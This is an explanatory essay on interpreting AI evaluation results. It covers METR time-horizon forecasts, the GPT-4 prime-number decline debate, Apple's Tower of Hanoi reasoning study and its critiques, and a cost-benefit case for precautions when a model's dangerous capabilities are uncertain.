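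The fitted line gave Opus 4.6 a much longer time horizon than the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's online followers expected on average. Most of the difference came from one very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen to publish scores that made its model look good, and lowered the prediction to about 8.7 hours. METR then reported a time horizon of 14.5 hours.

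The measured time horizon of 14.5 hours was 1.67 times the predicted 8.7 hours, but the gap was not surprising. METR's 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so it included the prediction. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 14.5 down to 6 is about two standard errors, so one standard error is a factor of about 1.57. The prediction was therefore about 1.1 standard errors below the measurement. Even if the true time horizon had been exactly 8.7 hours, measurement error would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. After METR corrected its estimate to 12 hours, the gap shrank to 0.8 standard errors.

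Agreement with such a wide interval is also weak support for the prediction, because a prediction of 40 hours would have fallen inside it as well. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, objects that intervals this wide fail to separate models that clearly differ in ability.

Comparing two models is more informative. The forecaster expected OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to reach 8.25 hours, almost level with Opus 4.6. METR's corrected estimate for Codex was 5.8 hours, less than half the figure for Opus 4.6. The forecast was too high for Codex and too low for Opus 4.6, so a mistake that inflated every time horizon by the same factor can't explain both misses.

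The forecaster's prediction was too fragile to overrule a direct measurement, because adding one new model's scores reversed it. On 20 February, the day METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, the forecaster added the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's high score on ARC-AGI-2 made that benchmark look easier, so Opus 4.6's score there counted for less. The revised forecast put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, the opposite of what METR found.

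Donahue later fitted a similar line to 14 reasoning models, in which the time horizon doubles with each gain of about 12 points on the capability scale. Opus 4.6 scored 9.4 points above Opus 4.5, and the line predicts a time horizon of about nine hours for it, even though the fit included METR's 12-hour result. Most plausibly, Opus 4.6 did improve, but more on METR's tasks than on other tests. Its measured time horizon would then be accurate for those tasks but somewhat overstate its general ability.

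The same method gave very different predictions of the time horizon of Anthropic's next large model, Claude Mythos Preview. Donahue predicted about 16 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* used Anthropic's internal version of the capability index and estimated 87 hours, assuming that the number of doublings in time horizon would be proportional to the jump on the index. METR's interval for an early version of the model was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes Donahue's prediction but not the 87-hour estimate.

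Donahue's success is less impressive than it looks. METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes METR's warning that measurements in this range are "unstable and less meaningful". Donahue also tried several other curves on a larger set of 19 models, and their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours. Cross-benchmark prediction can therefore reveal a gross error, such as a reported time horizon of 1,000 hours, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model improved by 50% or by 150%.

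### Sudden failures deserve the same scrutiny

An observer who checks only surprisingly high scores will underestimate AI systems. Suppose a model should score 60% on each of four tests, but faults change two of the results, giving 50, 60, 60 and 70. If the observer investigates only the 70 and corrects it to 60, the average falls to 57.5. Correcting the 50 as well brings the average back to 60. Developers are tempted to check only the low scores, but two widely reported failures show why low scores do need checking.

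#### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many people read a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers, while the June version identified 2.4%.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". It therefore tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". The article concluded that neither version could test for primes and that an update had merely changed which way GPT-4 guessed. It also examined the transcripts. In one, the March version listed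 all the divisors it needed to try, then announced the right conclusion without trying them.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* to include 500 composite numbers. In the new version, GPT-4's accuracy still fell sharply, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. When prompted to reason step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four.

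The choice of composites probably explains why the critics found no skill in the March version of GPT-4, while Chen and colleagues found a good deal in their revised study. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so the last digit shows that they aren't prime. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The critics had removed all numbers with small factors, which made this shortcut useless. The 84% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could ever test whether a number is prime.

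Another task gives the researchers better support. They asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 points, but it added only 3.2 points for the June version, which mostly skipped the steps.

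The decline was real for anyone who used those prompts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. AI as Normal Technology distinguishes what a model can do from what it does with a particular prompt, and accepts that a change in either can hurt users. A search for a prompt that made the June version write out its steps would have tested whether the ability was still there. If accuracy had recovered, the problem would have been how people were prompting the model.

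#### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

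The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero on puzzles beyond a certain size, and they began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. The most serious objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models as failing those cases. Lawsen also argued that long answers might exceed the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped deliberately to avoid writing out thousands of moves. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15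 disks, several models succeeded, but Lawsen ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion.

The scoring may also have made the collapse look more abrupt. One illegal move makes the whole solution wrong, just as one wrong token makes an exact-match answer wrong. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

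That effect does not explain all of the Apple results. In an appendix replying to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model averaged one mistake every 40 moves at every puzzle size, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. The model must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

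Output limits are also an unlikely cause. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. A model that stopped before reaching that limit would leave a correct but unfinished list, not an illegal move near the beginning. When the researchers turned off the randomness in one model's answers, its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

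They removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs but maintained that their finding still held, because models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They rejected the test in which models wrote a program because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. Writing a familiar program is a different ability from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake, so passing that test doesn't disprove the failures they reported.

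In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an outside group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found some support for each side. When they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

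The scores on the unsolvable puzzles were therefore meaningless, but the failure on the Tower of Hanoi was real under the conditions tested. The conclusion about fundamental barriers went well beyond either result. Carrying out long sequences without a mistake remains a separate research problem, which *LEAD* (2026) studies using the Tower of Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles.

Criticism of a disappointing result needs checking too. Lawsen wrote the comment largely with Claude Opus, and after publication corrected two mistakes in its calculation of output limits. Kellogg (2025) reports in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* that Lawsen intended the comment as satire. It would have been wrong to accept or dismiss the whole comment for that reason, because its objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct and its objection about output limits was mostly wrong.

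### Acting while the answer is unknown

Doubting a result means giving it less than a 100% chance of being correct, which is different from ignoring it and acting as if that chance were zero. The difference matters when a score suggests that a model has become dangerous, because a careful outside test can take weeks and a released model can cause harm in the meantime.

Let *p* be the probability that the gain is real, *C* the cost of taking precautions, and *L* the loss that the precautions would prevent if the gain is real. Precautions are worth their cost on average when:

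*pL* > *C*

Suppose a new model scores far above the trend on a test of breaking into computer networks, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the gain is real. Restricting access would cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million in damage if the model really has the skill. The expected saving is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million, which is three times the cost. The developer should therefore restrict access even though the score is probably an error. Restricting access stops being worthwhile only when the probability that the gain is real falls below the cost divided by the damage prevented, which here is 10%.

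False alarms have their own cost. At *p* = 0.3, seven out of ten precautions turn out to be unnecessary, and there is a 34% chance that the first three are all unnecessary. Each one uses up money, and people may stop listening to whoever keeps raising the alarm. If *F* is the cost of that lost credibility, the condition becomes:

*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*

With the same figures, the developer should still act unless a false alarm costs more than about 2.9 times as much as the precautions. Estimating *L* is the harder problem. Anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so the estimated loss needs as much scrutiny as the score.

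Temporary precautions reduce both kinds of harm. A developer can delay a release for two weeks while an outsider repeats the test, and announce beforehand which result would end the delay. If the alarm proves false, the public will have seen a planned check rather than a failed prediction.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had needed. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked more requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to require them under its own policy, but it applied them because it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for every previous model. Waiting for a definite answer would have meant either delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protection against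 severe, irreversible harm.

Ruling out dangerous abilities became harder in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for the next safety level, which concerns whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, so the tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who all said the model could not do that job. Such a survey is useful when a model has reached the top of a test, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a developer relies on the opinions of its own staff.

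The two kinds of evidence diverged further with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Donahue reports that it passed two of three thresholds that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work, yet only one of 18 staff members surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level research scientist. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, amid concern about its ability to attack computer systems. A month later, METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so anyone who had waited for a precise measurement before deciding on access would still not have had one.
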